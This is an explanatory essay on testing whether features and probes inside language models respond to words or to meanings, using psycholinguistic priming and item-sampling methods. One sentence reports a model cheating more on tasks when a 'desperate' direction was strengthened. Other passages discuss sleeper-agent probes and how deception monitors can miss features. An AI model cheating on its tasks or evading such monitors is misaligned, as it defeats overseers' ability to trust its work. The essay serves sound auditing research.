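# Word or Meaning: Testing What Features Inside Language Models Respond To

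## What does it mean for a feature to track a word rather than a meaning?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in those numbers that grow stronger or weaker with recognisable properties of the text, such as whether it mentions a bridge, contains a programming bug or involves someone lying. Auditors, who check models for dangerous behaviour, would like to use these patterns as detectors. A pattern that reliably accompanied deception or harmful intent could warn auditors even when the model's answer looked harmless.

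People or other models name these patterns, mostly by looking at which texts produce them, and texts about a thing usually contain the words for it. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) gives a simple example. A classifier that reads a model's internal numbers separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence. The classifier may have found the model's representation of anger, or only its representation of the word "furious". Both explanations predict this result, but they predict different results for one of Keeman's test stories, in which a man finds his brother's signature on the form that emptied his daughter's college fund, picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. The story contains no word for anger, so a classifier that detects only the word would miss it.

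### Activations, probes, features and labels

A model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, splits "cappuccino" into several tokens, including "app". The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), and at each layer the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation.

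Each layer adds to the list that the layer below passed up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation at layer $\ell$ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, which depends only on which token it is. The attention terms bring in information from other tokens, and the MLP terms transform what is already there. The sum therefore includes a term that identifies the word at every depth. Later layers can cancel this term but don't have to, so a detector can generally still read the word.

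A linear probe is a very simple detector that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as angry and neutral sentences, and the fitting procedure uses any difference between the two groups that helps tell them apart.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries are its features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

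People can't label millions of features by hand, so language models do it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a model receives the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. A scoring step then checks whether the description predicts when the feature activates on texts the labelling model has not seen.

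### Why the usual evidence cannot decide

Suppose the twenty texts that most strongly activate a feature all describe furious people. Most of them will contain "furious", "livid" or "rage", because people use such words when they write about anger. A labelling model that reads these texts will probably write "anger", but "words for anger" would fit them equally well. The scoring step doesn't help much in choosing between the two labels, since it uses the same sort of text, where both predict nearly the same activations.

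Even examples chosen to be clear can leave open whether a feature tracks words or meaning. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling goes wrong, contrasts a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which it treats as a semantic concept, with one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which it treats as a linguistic pattern. It seems safe to say that the second feature tracks spelling, but a feature for textbook vocabulary would fire on the same three mathematical terms as a feature for mathematics. Testing more such terms would not separate the two, but testing a sentence about how steeply a hill rises at each step might, because it describes a derivative without mathematical vocabulary.

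In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of Anthropic's work using Llama 3.1 and publicly available SAEs. One feature, labeled "references to coffee", fired on both "coffee" and "coffin" because it responded to the token "coff". They then suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model continued with "coffin", while the modified one used "casket", which fits the same meaning but doesn't contain "coff".

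In this case, the intervention, which researchers call steering, happened to expose the difference, but often it will not. Keeman points to an experiment in which strengthening a direction for "desperate" made a model cheat more on its tasks. The experiment shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not whether it represents desperation or just the word "desperate" and others closely associated with it.

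*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* argues that even an accurate label does not identify a feature uniquely, because many features can fit the same description. Ronge and colleagues found three features in different layers that were all labeled "references to coffee" but had different activation patterns. An auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" and takes the first result could easily pick the wrong feature.

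### The steps from token to assertion

The division between "word" and "meaning" used so far is too crude. A feature could respond to at least seven things: a token, a word, a stock phrase, layout and register, the topic, the situation described, or what the text asserts. There are published examples of most of these.

The "coff" feature responds to a token, but other features respond to whole words, stock phrases or layout. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that fires on the word "exposure" even when a photographer is adjusting a camera. Another feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, depends on stock phrases. It fires after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. Templeton and colleagues report features that respond to a particular position in a list whatever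 the item is, and others that fire across all kinds of prompts formatted as a chat with an assistant. Features can also track register, the kind of writing a text belongs to.

Topic causes more trouble because it brings a whole vocabulary with it, and banning the keyword leaves the rest of that vocabulary in place. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured this effect using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order, and used the average to predict which of twelve emotions the story conveyed. A model had written the stories under instructions never to name the emotion. The predictions were still correct 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for uniform guessing. For example,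 a story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife can leave out "desperate" and still contain the words that usually surround it.

The result shows that the absence of the keyword is weaker evidence for meaning than it looks. It doesn't show that a model has only word associations, because language models do better than these averages on several of Barenholtz's tests, sometimes by a wide margin.

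To show that a feature responds to the situation described, a test also has to keep the vocabulary the same. Keeman pairs the college-fund story with a neutral version that has the same father, brother, phone and bank statement, but in which the balance has grown by four per cent. This controls vocabulary much better than an unrelated neutral text would, though only the angry version contains "zero" and "withdrawal". Program code allows better control. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the function name "bar" when the program defines the function to add numbers, but not when it defines it to multiply them. The name is the same in both programs, so the feature can't be responding to the name.

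The last step is what the text asserts. "He never lied to her" uses a word for lying and is about lying, but denies that any lying took place. Word associations can sometimes reflect even what a text asserts. In Barenholtz's tests on sentences about pain, averaged word vectors gave much lower scores to injuries described as painless than to painful ones. A test meant to require understanding the claim could therefore be passed without that understanding, presumably because people describe numbness and agony in different words.

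A single token can activate features at several of these steps at once. Templeton and colleagues found that the five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the landmark itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks in general. Someone searching for a Golden Gate Bridge detector with only that prompt would find all five plausible.

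### Invariance and specificity

Two properties make the question testable. A feature has invariance if it keeps responding when the surface form changes and the meaning does not. It has specificity if it stays silent when the usual words are present and the meaning is not. With deception by the speaker as the concept, four kinds of text are possible:

| | Usual words present | Usual words absent |
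|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | "I lied to you about the money." | "I told her the money was still there. I had spent it in March." |
| **Concept absent** | "The seminar covers theories of lying and deception." | "The train leaves at nine." |

Most texts in ordinary collections fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where a detector of words and a detector of deception give the same results. Suppose a test set has 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest texts, and the usual words appear in 950 of the deceptive texts and 50 of the honest ones. A detector that responds only to the words classifies 95 per cent of the texts correctly, but it misses all 50 deceptive texts that avoid the words and flags all 50 honest texts that use them.

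Lacking invariance and lacking specificity cause different problems for an auditor. A detector without invariance misses deception expressed in unusual words, which a deceptive model might well use. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compares such a detector to a depression screening test that catches only patients who say "I am depressed". A detector without specificity raises false alarms, such as when a user asks for help with an essay on fraud. If it does so for every such essay, people will soon stop reading its alarms.

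Existing measurements cover these properties unevenly. Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is reliably present in the context when the feature is active, which is close to the definition above but easier to satisfy. They had a language model grade about a thousand activations for each of four features and found that strong activations matched the description well. The model graded only texts on which the feature had fired, so the test could not detect misses. It could detect a false alarm only if the collection happened to contain a text with the right words and the wrong meaning. Templeton and colleagues report that they found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description, partly because it is hard to generate such text without bias. As a basic check, they showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on descriptions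 of the bridge in several other languages.

### From Anthropic's list to current audits

The same 2024 paper did much to interest auditors in features. Its appendix lists about ninety features of Claude 3 Sonnet that might matter for safety, under headings such as power-seeking behaviour, weapons of mass destruction, and deception and social manipulation. Claude wrote most of the feature descriptions.

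In terms of the seven steps, the entries on the list vary widely. The list describes one as a feature for the word "vulnerability" in discussions of computer security. Another responds to a video game about paperclips. The deception heading includes both "People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public" and a feature for text that expresses an opinion, so the headings are a poor guide to what the features respond to.

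Templeton and colleagues print five excerpts for the feature about biding one's time and hiding one's strength, and three of them contain "bide" or "biding" followed by "time". The other two, about a man who kept quiet for ten years and an army too weak to attack, are better evidence that the feature responds to more than the phrase. The evidence for tracking meaning looks stronger for the feature about treacherous turns, because its excerpts have no obvious keyword in common. They concern a company buyer who changes the terms once the deal is done, a platform that brings in advertisements once it dominates the market, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after a confession. Five excerpts from among the strongest activations cannot settle whether either feature tracks a word or a meaning, but they suggest that an auditor should doubt the feature about biding one's time first.

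The researchers asked readers not to infer too much. They distinguished knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and said the work does not show that any feature is useful for safety. This caution concerns a step beyond all seven above. A feature could respond perfectly to deception in a text and still give no information about whether the model is deceiving anyone, because a model has to represent deceit even to summarise a spy novel. The researchers thought the question to pursue was when such features activate.

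By late 2026, auditors were using these tools even though that question was still largely open. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that run probes on a model's layers to catch malicious intent, and others that raise an alert when unexpected SAE features become active. They also list probes as a promising way to audit a model before release for hidden backdoors, misaligned values and awareness of being evaluated. For such audits they prioritize recall, the share of real cases that a method catches, and a detector that lacks invariance has lower recall. They accept probes for early detection and for deciding what to examine further, but reject them as a basis for judging whether a model is safe.

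One of their examples shows that a high score can reveal little about what a detector responds to. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built a probe for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They paired questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the model's activations on the two answers. The resulting direction identified triggered misbehaviour with an AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) above 99 per cent. This score doesn't establish that the probe had found the model's sense of danger, because, as the researchers explained, triggered and untriggered prompts lay so far apart in the activations that many directions would have separated them.

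Labels can also mislead in the other direction, since a feature with a harmless description could contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and declares the model safer. If the team chose those features by their labels, it could have missed a harmful feature with a harmless label.

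## How do psycholinguists separate word form from meaning?

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone studied the inside of a language model. A person who has just read "bread" recognises "butter" a little faster than usual. This could be because of the words' meanings, how often they occur together, or the letters they share. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, usually can't observe which of these is the cause, so they choose words for which the explanations predict different results.

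### Lexical decision and priming

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and decides as quickly as possible whether it is a word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed twelve high-school students two strings at a time, one above the other. The students pressed a "yes" key if both strings were words and a "no" key otherwise. The nonwords were pronounceable strings such as "marb", made by changing at least one letter of a real word, so the students could not spot them at a glance.

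Some pairs were words that people readily associate, such as "bread" and "butter" or "nurse" and "doctor". The experimenters swapped the partners to make unassociated pairs such as "bread" and "doctor". On average the students took 855 milliseconds to accept an associated pair and 940 to accept an unassociated one. Eleven of the twelve students were faster on associated pairs by more than 30 milliseconds. Because both conditions used the same words, word length or familiarity can't explain the difference of 85 milliseconds. A second group of students, who judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both nonwords), showed a difference of 117 milliseconds.

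Meyer and Schvaneveldt warned against concluding that the students must have understood the words. If memory stores associated words close together, and moving between nearby locations takes less time, a student would find "butter" quickly after "bread" even if the student retrieved only the fact that "butter" is a word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt had also picked their pairs from lists of the words people most often produce when given another word. Such lists record which words go together, and Barenholtz's averaged word vectors capture much the same information without any understanding of a text.

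Later experiments usually present the two words one after the other. The first word, the prime, appears briefly, and the participant responds only to the second, the target. The priming effect is the response time after an unrelated prime minus the response time after a related one. A participant who notices that a medical word usually follows "nurse" can guess what is coming, and the effect then reflects guessing as well as reading. Experimenters discourage this by keeping related pairs rare and the interval between prime and target short. Hutchison, Neely and Johnson found in 2001 that the proportion of related pairs influenced priming when the target appeared 300 milliseconds after the prime, but not at 167 milliseconds.

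### Corner and corn

A more thorough way to stop people guessing is to hide the prime. In masked priming, a row of hash marks appears for about half a second, followed by the prime in lowercase for around a twentieth of a second, and then the target in capitals in the same place. Most participants don't notice the prime, but it still affects how fast they respond.

Rastle, Davis and New (2004), in *The Broth in My Brother's Brothel*, used this technique with primes that lasted about 42 milliseconds. All their primes contained the target, but they differed in what else they shared with it:

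| Prime and target | Same opening letters | Looks like a stem plus a suffix | Related in meaning | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaner, CLEAN | yes | yes | yes | between 20 and 30 ms |
| corner, CORN | yes | yes | no | between 20 and 30 ms |
| brothel, BROTH | yes | no | no | under 5 ms |

"Cleaner" contains the stem "clean" and is related to it in meaning. "Corner" looks like "corn" plus the common suffix "-er", but its meaning is unrelated to corn. "Brothel" starts with the letters of "broth", but "-el" is not a common English suffix. Lupker and Spinelli (2023) summarise the finding that words like "cleaner" and "corner" both prime the shorter words inside them more than words like "brothel" do. Rastle and colleagues concluded that an early stage of reading strips off anything spelled like a suffix, before meaning can affect the split.

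Without the middle row of the table, the experiment would have compared only "cleaner" with "brothel", and the advantage of about 20 milliseconds beyond what shared letters can produce would have looked like an effect of meaning. That conclusion would have been wrong even with a sound control for letters, because the effect came from a spelling pattern that usually carries meaning. A feature in a language model could mislead an auditor in the same way. It might not respond to individual keywords but still respond to a sentence pattern that liars often use, and the auditor could detect this only by testing texts that contain the pattern but no lie.

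Researchers disagree about whether meaning plays a part this early. Feldman, O'Connor and Moscoso del Prado Martín (2009) found more masked priming for pairs related in meaning than for pairs like "corner" and "corn", and argued that meaning contributes from the start. Researchers disagree less about what happens later. When the prime stays on the screen long enough to read, "cleaner" still helps people recognize "clean", but "corner" generally stops helping them recognize "corn".

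### Translations that share no letters

Translation allows the opposite test, in which the word's form changes but its meaning stays the same. Spanish and English would suit this test poorly because they share an alphabet and many similar words. Gollan, Forster and Frost (1997), in *Translation priming with different scripts*, tested people who spoke Hebrew and English, which have no letters in common. Words in different scripts can still sound alike, as the Hebrew and English words for "telephone" do, so the researchers tested such pairs, known as cognates, separately from translations that are alike only in meaning.

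Masked primes shown for 50 milliseconds in a participant's stronger language sped up responses to their translations by 36 milliseconds in one experiment and 52 in another. These pairs were alike only in meaning, so letters and sound can't explain the effect. Cognates, which also share sound, produced more priming, so sound evidently contributes too. Primes in the weaker language had almost no effect on targets in the stronger one. The differences were 9 milliseconds in the expected direction and 4 in the opposite direction, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

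Other laboratories also failed to find priming from the weaker language, and some theorists developed accounts that ruled it out. One proposed that people store second-language words in a different kind of memory, from which they could not influence first-language words. Wen and van Heuven (2016), in *Non-cognate translation priming in masked priming lexical decision experiments*, tested this by combining 64 results from 24 articles. They expressed each effect as $d$, the average priming effect divided by how much it varies from participant to participant. The combined value was 0.86 from the stronger language to the weaker and 0.31 in the other direction, still clearly above zero.

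The pattern that the theories were meant to explain was therefore largely due to a lack of statistical power. Wen and van Heuven calculated that an experiment needs about 10 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the larger effect and 66 for the smaller. They could not include unpublished experiments, which are more likely to have found nothing, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller. They also found no reliable difference between language pairs that share a script and pairs that do not. This is some evidence against Gollan and colleagues' suggestion that an unfamiliar-looking prime might help readers by signalling which language to search.

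An auditor can learn as much from the failed experiments as from the successful ones. If a feature doesn't respond to a translated text, it may have no access to the meaning, or the test may have been too small to detect a weak response.

### One word with two meanings

Ambiguous words reverse the translation design, since one form has two meanings. "Bugs" can mean insects or hidden microphones. People who hear the word in a sentence rarely notice the second meaning, which suggests that context selects the right one at once. An earlier experiment seemed to confirm this, because when the context strongly favored one meaning, people responded as fast after an ambiguous word as after an unambiguous one. Swinney (1979), in *Lexical Access During Sentence Comprehension*, suspected that the experiment had measured responses too late.

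Swinney's participants made lexical decisions about words on a screen while listening to a passage about a government building, in which a man found "spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in the corner of a room. As "bugs" ended, the screen showed "ant", which fits the insect meaning, "spy", which fits the microphone meaning, or "sew", which is related to neither. Participants recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than "sew", even though the sentence had already mentioned spiders and roaches. When the word on the screen appeared three syllables later, they recognised only "ant" faster than "sew".

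Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, tested whether both meanings were active only because they were about equally common. They used words with one dominant meaning, which people give at least 75 per cent of the time, and a rare one, which people give less than 25 per cent of the time. According to *Cross modal lexical decision*, an online introduction to the method, both meanings again produced priming immediately, whichever one the sentence favoured, but after 1.5 seconds only the meaning that fitted the sentence did. Later researchers have questioned whether context has no influence at first, but the narrowing afterwards is well established.

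The same listener would have passed or failed a test of specificity depending on when the test took place, even with the same word in the same sentence. The early response to "spy" reflects a stage at which the listener had activated all the word's possible meanings, and doesn't imply that the listener misunderstood the sentence.

### Decoding words from brain activity

The experiments so far infer what happens in the mind from the speed of a key press. Brain imaging is closer to research on language models because it provides a pattern of numbers on which researchers can train a classifier. In *Brain-Based Translation*, Correia, Formisano and colleagues (2014) scanned people who knew both Dutch and English as they listened to four one-syllable animal names in each language, such as "horse" and its Dutch equivalent "paard". The scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Three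 speakers recorded each word so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising a particular recording.

The researchers trained classifiers to identify which animal name a person was hearing from their brain activity, and tested them in two ways. When the training and test words came from the same language, the classifiers succeeded with activity from many parts of the brain. That success could reflect sound or meaning, since animal names differ in both. The second test ruled out sound by training the classifiers on words in one language and testing them on translations in the other, such as "horse" and "paard", which sound nothing alike. Here the classifiers succeeded only with activity from a few small regions, including part of the left anterior temporal lobe, which other research connects with knowledge of concepts.

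The gap between the two maps shows how much ordinary decoding accuracy can overstate the evidence that a brain region represents meaning. In many regions, a classifier passed the standard test of identifying the word but failed on its translation. Even successful transfer might not reflect shared meaning, because a bilingual who hears "horse" may silently think of "paard", and the brain would then process the Dutch sound too. Masked priming leaves little time for silent translation, but a scanner that measures slow changes in blood flow can't rule it out.

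### Matching and norming the words

Unlike most designs, the 1971 experiment had the advantage of using the same words in every condition, because it swapped them between pairs. Rastle and colleagues used three groups of targets, each with its own words, such as "clean", "corn" and "broth", and people recognise some words faster than others whatever comes before them. The researchers could compare each target with itself after an unrelated prime, but they also had to make sure that the three groups were similar.

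A word's frequency in print and its length both strongly affect how quickly people respond to it. Meyer and Schvaneveldt took their frequencies from a count of American English. Their words had a median of 59 occurrences per million but ranged from fewer than one to 1,747, so an unlucky division into groups could easily have produced a difference unrelated to meaning. Word length can also differ systematically between languages. In an early experiment by Meyer and Ruddy (1974), the English words averaged 5.4 letters and the German words 6.3, which complicates any comparison of response times between the two languages.

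Computers can count a word's letters and occurrences, but other properties require people's judgements. Psychologists call the collected judgements norms. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) gathered ratings of concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something one can see or touch, for about 40,000 English words and short expressions on a five-point scale. Concreteness can determine whether an effect appears. Jin (1990) found priming between associated words from two languages only when the words were concrete. Researchers can also use norms to define experimental conditions. Onifer and Swinney used them to decide which meaning of a word was dominant.

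Each additional property that an experimenter matches leaves fewer words to choose from, and the remaining words may be unusual. Anne Cutler complained about this in 1981 and asked, in her paper's subtitle, whether anyone would still be able to run a psycholinguistic experiment in 1990. A researcher who picks the stimuli by hand could also favour a hypothesis without meaning to, even when the words match on every published measure. Forster (2000) showed that experienced researchers can predict, to some extent, which of two equally frequent words people will recognise faster. Picking at random from all the words that meet the criteria avoids this bias.

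### Words are a sample too

An effect found with perfectly matched words may still not hold for other words. Correia and colleagues used four animal names, but their conclusion concerns concepts in general. Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, argued that psychologists routinely generalized this way without statistical justification. They tested whether an effect would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. In statistical terms, they treated the words as a fixed effect, as though the words in the experiment were the only ones of interest.

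The problem is easiest to see if one writes $d_{si}$ for the priming effect that person $s$ shows on word $i$:

$$d_{si} = \beta + a_s + b_i + e_{si}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average effect in the whole population of people and words, $a_s$ is how far this person departs from it, $b_i$ is how far this word does, and $e_{si}$ is noise. If $S$ people all respond to the same $I$ words, the average of the measurements has a variance of

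$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{S I}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the corresponding term. Testing more people shrinks the first and last terms, but does nothing to the middle one. Suppose the true effect differs from word to word with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. With four words, the choice of words alone gives the average a standard error of 20 milliseconds, even with a million participants. With a hundred words it is 4 milliseconds. An analysis that leaves out the middle term will often find a reliable effect where there is only a lucky selection of words.

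Clark's remedy was to run two analyses, one across participants and one across words, and to combine them. Each produces an $F$ ratio, which is larger when the effect is large compared with the variation in it. The combined statistic is

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

with $F_1$ from the analysis across participants and $F_2$ from the one across words. It is always smaller than either. In their first experiment Meyer and Schvaneveldt reported an $F_1$ of 20.6 for the effect of association and, as was normal then, no $F_2$. If $F_2$ had been 4.5, each analysis would have passed the usual threshold of about 4 by itself, but the combined value of 3.7 would not. Many later experiments with other words have put this particular effect beyond doubt. Some of its contemporaries did worse. Rubenstein, Garfield and Millikan had reported in 1970 that people recognise words with several meanings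 faster than words with one, and when Clark reanalysed the result with words as a sample, it was no longer significant.

Researchers now mostly use mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation among people and among words together. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) did much to make this standard practice. These models treat both people and words as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations.

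Better statistics can't make up for too few words, however. The translation experiments that Wen and van Heuven combined used between 12 and 80 words per condition, usually with no reason given. For priming from the weaker language to the stronger, the number of words accounted for about three-quarters of the real variation between experiments, and the number of participants for none. Their fitted line gives a $d$ of about 0.2 for an experiment with 12 words per condition and nearly 0.9 for one with 80. The underlying priming presumably stays the same, but a longer list gives a less noisy average for each participant, which makes the effect easier to see.

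### What carries over to language models

Several difficulties don't arise when the subject is a model. Researchers can read its activations at every layer and token, so they don't have to reconstruct the process from a single key press. A model also carries nothing over between separate prompts, so it can receive every text in every condition, and an experimenter can compute $d_{si}$ for each item directly. Meyer and Schvaneveldt, by contrast, had to divide their pairs among six lists so that no student saw a string twice.

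Reaction time has no close equivalent in language models. Standard models pass each token through the same number of layers, whether the word is easy or hard, so there is no delay to measure. Activation strength can take its place, but it is a less convenient scale than milliseconds, because an activation of 3 may be strong for one feature and weak for another. There is also no true counterpart to a masked prime, because a model processes every token in full.

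Swinney's listeners settled on one meaning of "bugs" over a few syllables, and a language model may likewise do so over several layers or over the tokens that follow. A feature that responds to the wrong meaning in an early layer has not necessarily failed if the auditor plans to use a later layer. Most current language models also process text from left to right, so the activation on an ambiguous word cannot reflect the words after it. In "the bugs that the spies had planted", for example, the activation on "bugs" contains no information from the word "spies".

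Norms need the most care, because they describe people. For a model, the relevant measures are how often a word appears in its training data, which developers seldom publish, and how many tokens the word contains. Human norms don't show, for example, that "coffee" and "coffin" share a token. Human ratings of how concrete a word is, or which of its meanings is dominant, may also differ from what a particular model has learned. Researchers can collect some norms from the model itself, for instance by counting tokens or measuring the probability it assigns to each word in context. They still need human judgements to decide what a text conveys, since the model's own ratings could share the errors that the test is meant to detect.

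Clark's argument applies even more strongly to language models. One model amounts to one participant, and running it again on the same text normally produces the same activations, so all the evidence that a finding will generalise to new texts has to come from the variety of the texts. Language models can write thousands of test stories in an afternoon, but if these are variations on ten plots, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to thousands. The analysis then has to treat both plot and story as random effects. A conclusion about language models in general would also require a sample of models.

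## How is such an experiment run on a model's activations?

The researcher defines the concept first, because the definition determines which responses count as errors. Suppose deception is defined as trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A poker bluff is then deception, but an honest mistake isn't. A lie told by a villain in a novel also counts, unless the definition covers only lies that the model itself tells. A researcher who settles such cases after looking at the activations can bias the result in almost any direction.

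### Writing the four sets of texts

The test needs texts for all four combinations of the concept and its usual words. Most of the work goes into the two cells that ordinary collections leave nearly empty. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a set by crossing the purpose of a prompt with its layout. It helps to write the texts in groups of four about the same scenario:

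| | Usual words present | Usual words absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive** | "The brakes were fine. The mechanic lied to her, and she paid for new ones." | "The brakes were fine. The mechanic told her they would fail within a week, and she paid for new ones." |
| **Honest** | "The brakes were worn. The mechanic did not lie to her, and she paid for new ones." | "The brakes were worn. The mechanic told her they would fail within a week, and she paid for new ones." |

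The two texts on the right differ by one word, so in this scenario a feature can detect the lie only by combining what the mechanic said with the state of the brakes. The word that makes the statement a lie has to vary across scenarios, or "fine" will itself become a cue for deception.

The honest text that contains "lie" is a denial, but a researcher can also fill that cell with texts that use the word in another sense. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, took such texts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. These texts are an easier test than denials, because a feature for violence as a topic would correctly not fire on a question about Python, while a feature for lying as a topic would fire on a denial.

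The researcher needs a list of banned words for the keyword-free cell. Keeman banned synonyms of each emotion, variants such as "furiously", and phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman also wrote stories for all eight emotions in each of six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal and inheritance. If all the angry stories had involved stolen money, a feature for financial betrayal would have looked like a feature for anger.

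### Checking the texts

People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should read each text and judge whether it contains the concept. If they can't find the deception in a keyword-free story, it is not an error for the feature to stay inactive. Such stories can work well; in clinical research that Keeman cites, people recognised the intended emotion from the situation alone more than 80 per cent of the time. But Keeman alone wrote the emotion stories and checked them mainly with software, so their labels depend heavily on one psychologist's judgement.

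Researchers use word lists to find keywords that slipped through. Keeman used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 English words to emotions. These words made up 6.0 per cent of the emotional stories and 7.1 per cent of the neutral ones, so the ban had worked. The two sets still scored differently on a second tool, VADER, which adds up how positive or negative the words in a text are. None of the 441 strongly charged words VADER found named an emotion, but some were topic words such as "death" and "died".

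Emotional stories may also be more vivid than neutral ones. Keeman therefore added 48 detailed passages without human stakes, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass. A probe that fires on these too is probably responding to rich description.

Texts can differ in ways a reader wouldn't notice, such as how many tokens a word takes up. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes replacing nouns such as "pumpkin" and "gnome" with "stone" and "bear" so that every noun was a single token. When no single-token word is available, the researcher can adjust for the difference in the statistics, as in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026). Texts can also differ in length. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters, while the users' messages had a median of 113. To remove this difference, Devbunova sorted both into 30 bands by length and drew equal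 numbers from each band.

### Choosing a layer, a token and a way to pool

A text of 80 tokens produces 2,560 activations in a model with 32 layers, and the experimenter has to reduce them to one response. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares four ways of pooling, or combining, the tokens' activations in one layer. A probe can use the average activation, use only the last token's activation, score every stretch of 16 tokens and keep the highest score, or learn how much weight to give each token.

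A simple way to score a text on an SAE feature is to take the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but longer texts then tend to score higher. If a feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will fire somewhere in about 8 per cent of 80-token texts and 33 per cent of 400-token texts. If the honest texts were 80 tokens long and the deceptive texts 400, this feature would seem to detect deception.

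Researchers often read activations at the last token because it can draw on everything before it, but the results there may differ from those at other tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the earlier version still worked on the post-trained version at the tokens of the text, but they worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

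A difference between layers can look small until probes are tested on a new dataset. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On short answers from Llama 3.1, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 and the same kind of probe on a top layer scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the researchers left the test dataset out of the training data, the middle-layer score fell to 0.46 and the top-layer score fell to 0.26.

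The experimenter should make these choices on separate texts, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. The experimenter should also report the choices. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran twelve versions of one published procedure, all consistent with its description but differing in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. These details accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variation in the scores, roughly ten times as much as the differences between the models.

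### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests a feature labelled "deception" on 100 scenarios, each written in all four versions, and counts a response whenever the feature's activation passes a fixed threshold.

| | Deception words present | Deception words absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive texts** | 92% | 35% |
| **Honest texts** | 60% | 4% |

Write $p_{11}$ for the share in the top-left cell, $p_{10}$ for the top right, $p_{01}$ for the bottom left and $p_{00}$ for the bottom right. The meaning effect is the difference that deception makes when the words stay the same, averaged over the two columns:

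$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11} - p_{01}) + (p_{10} - p_{00})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.32 + 0.31) = 0.315$$

The word effect is the difference that the words make when the meaning stays the same:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11} - p_{10}) + (p_{01} - p_{00})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.57 + 0.56) = 0.565$$

The interaction measures whether deception makes more difference when the words are present than when they are absent:

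$$I = (p_{11} - p_{01}) - (p_{10} - p_{00}) = 0.32 - 0.31 = 0.01$$

The feature responds to both meaning and words, but the words matter nearly twice as much. The interaction is close to zero, so the two effects add up. If a feature instead fired on 92 per cent of deceptive texts with the words and on 4 per cent of all other texts, its meaning and word effects would both be 0.44. Its interaction of 0.88 would show that it needs both at once, which the two equal effects alone would not reveal.

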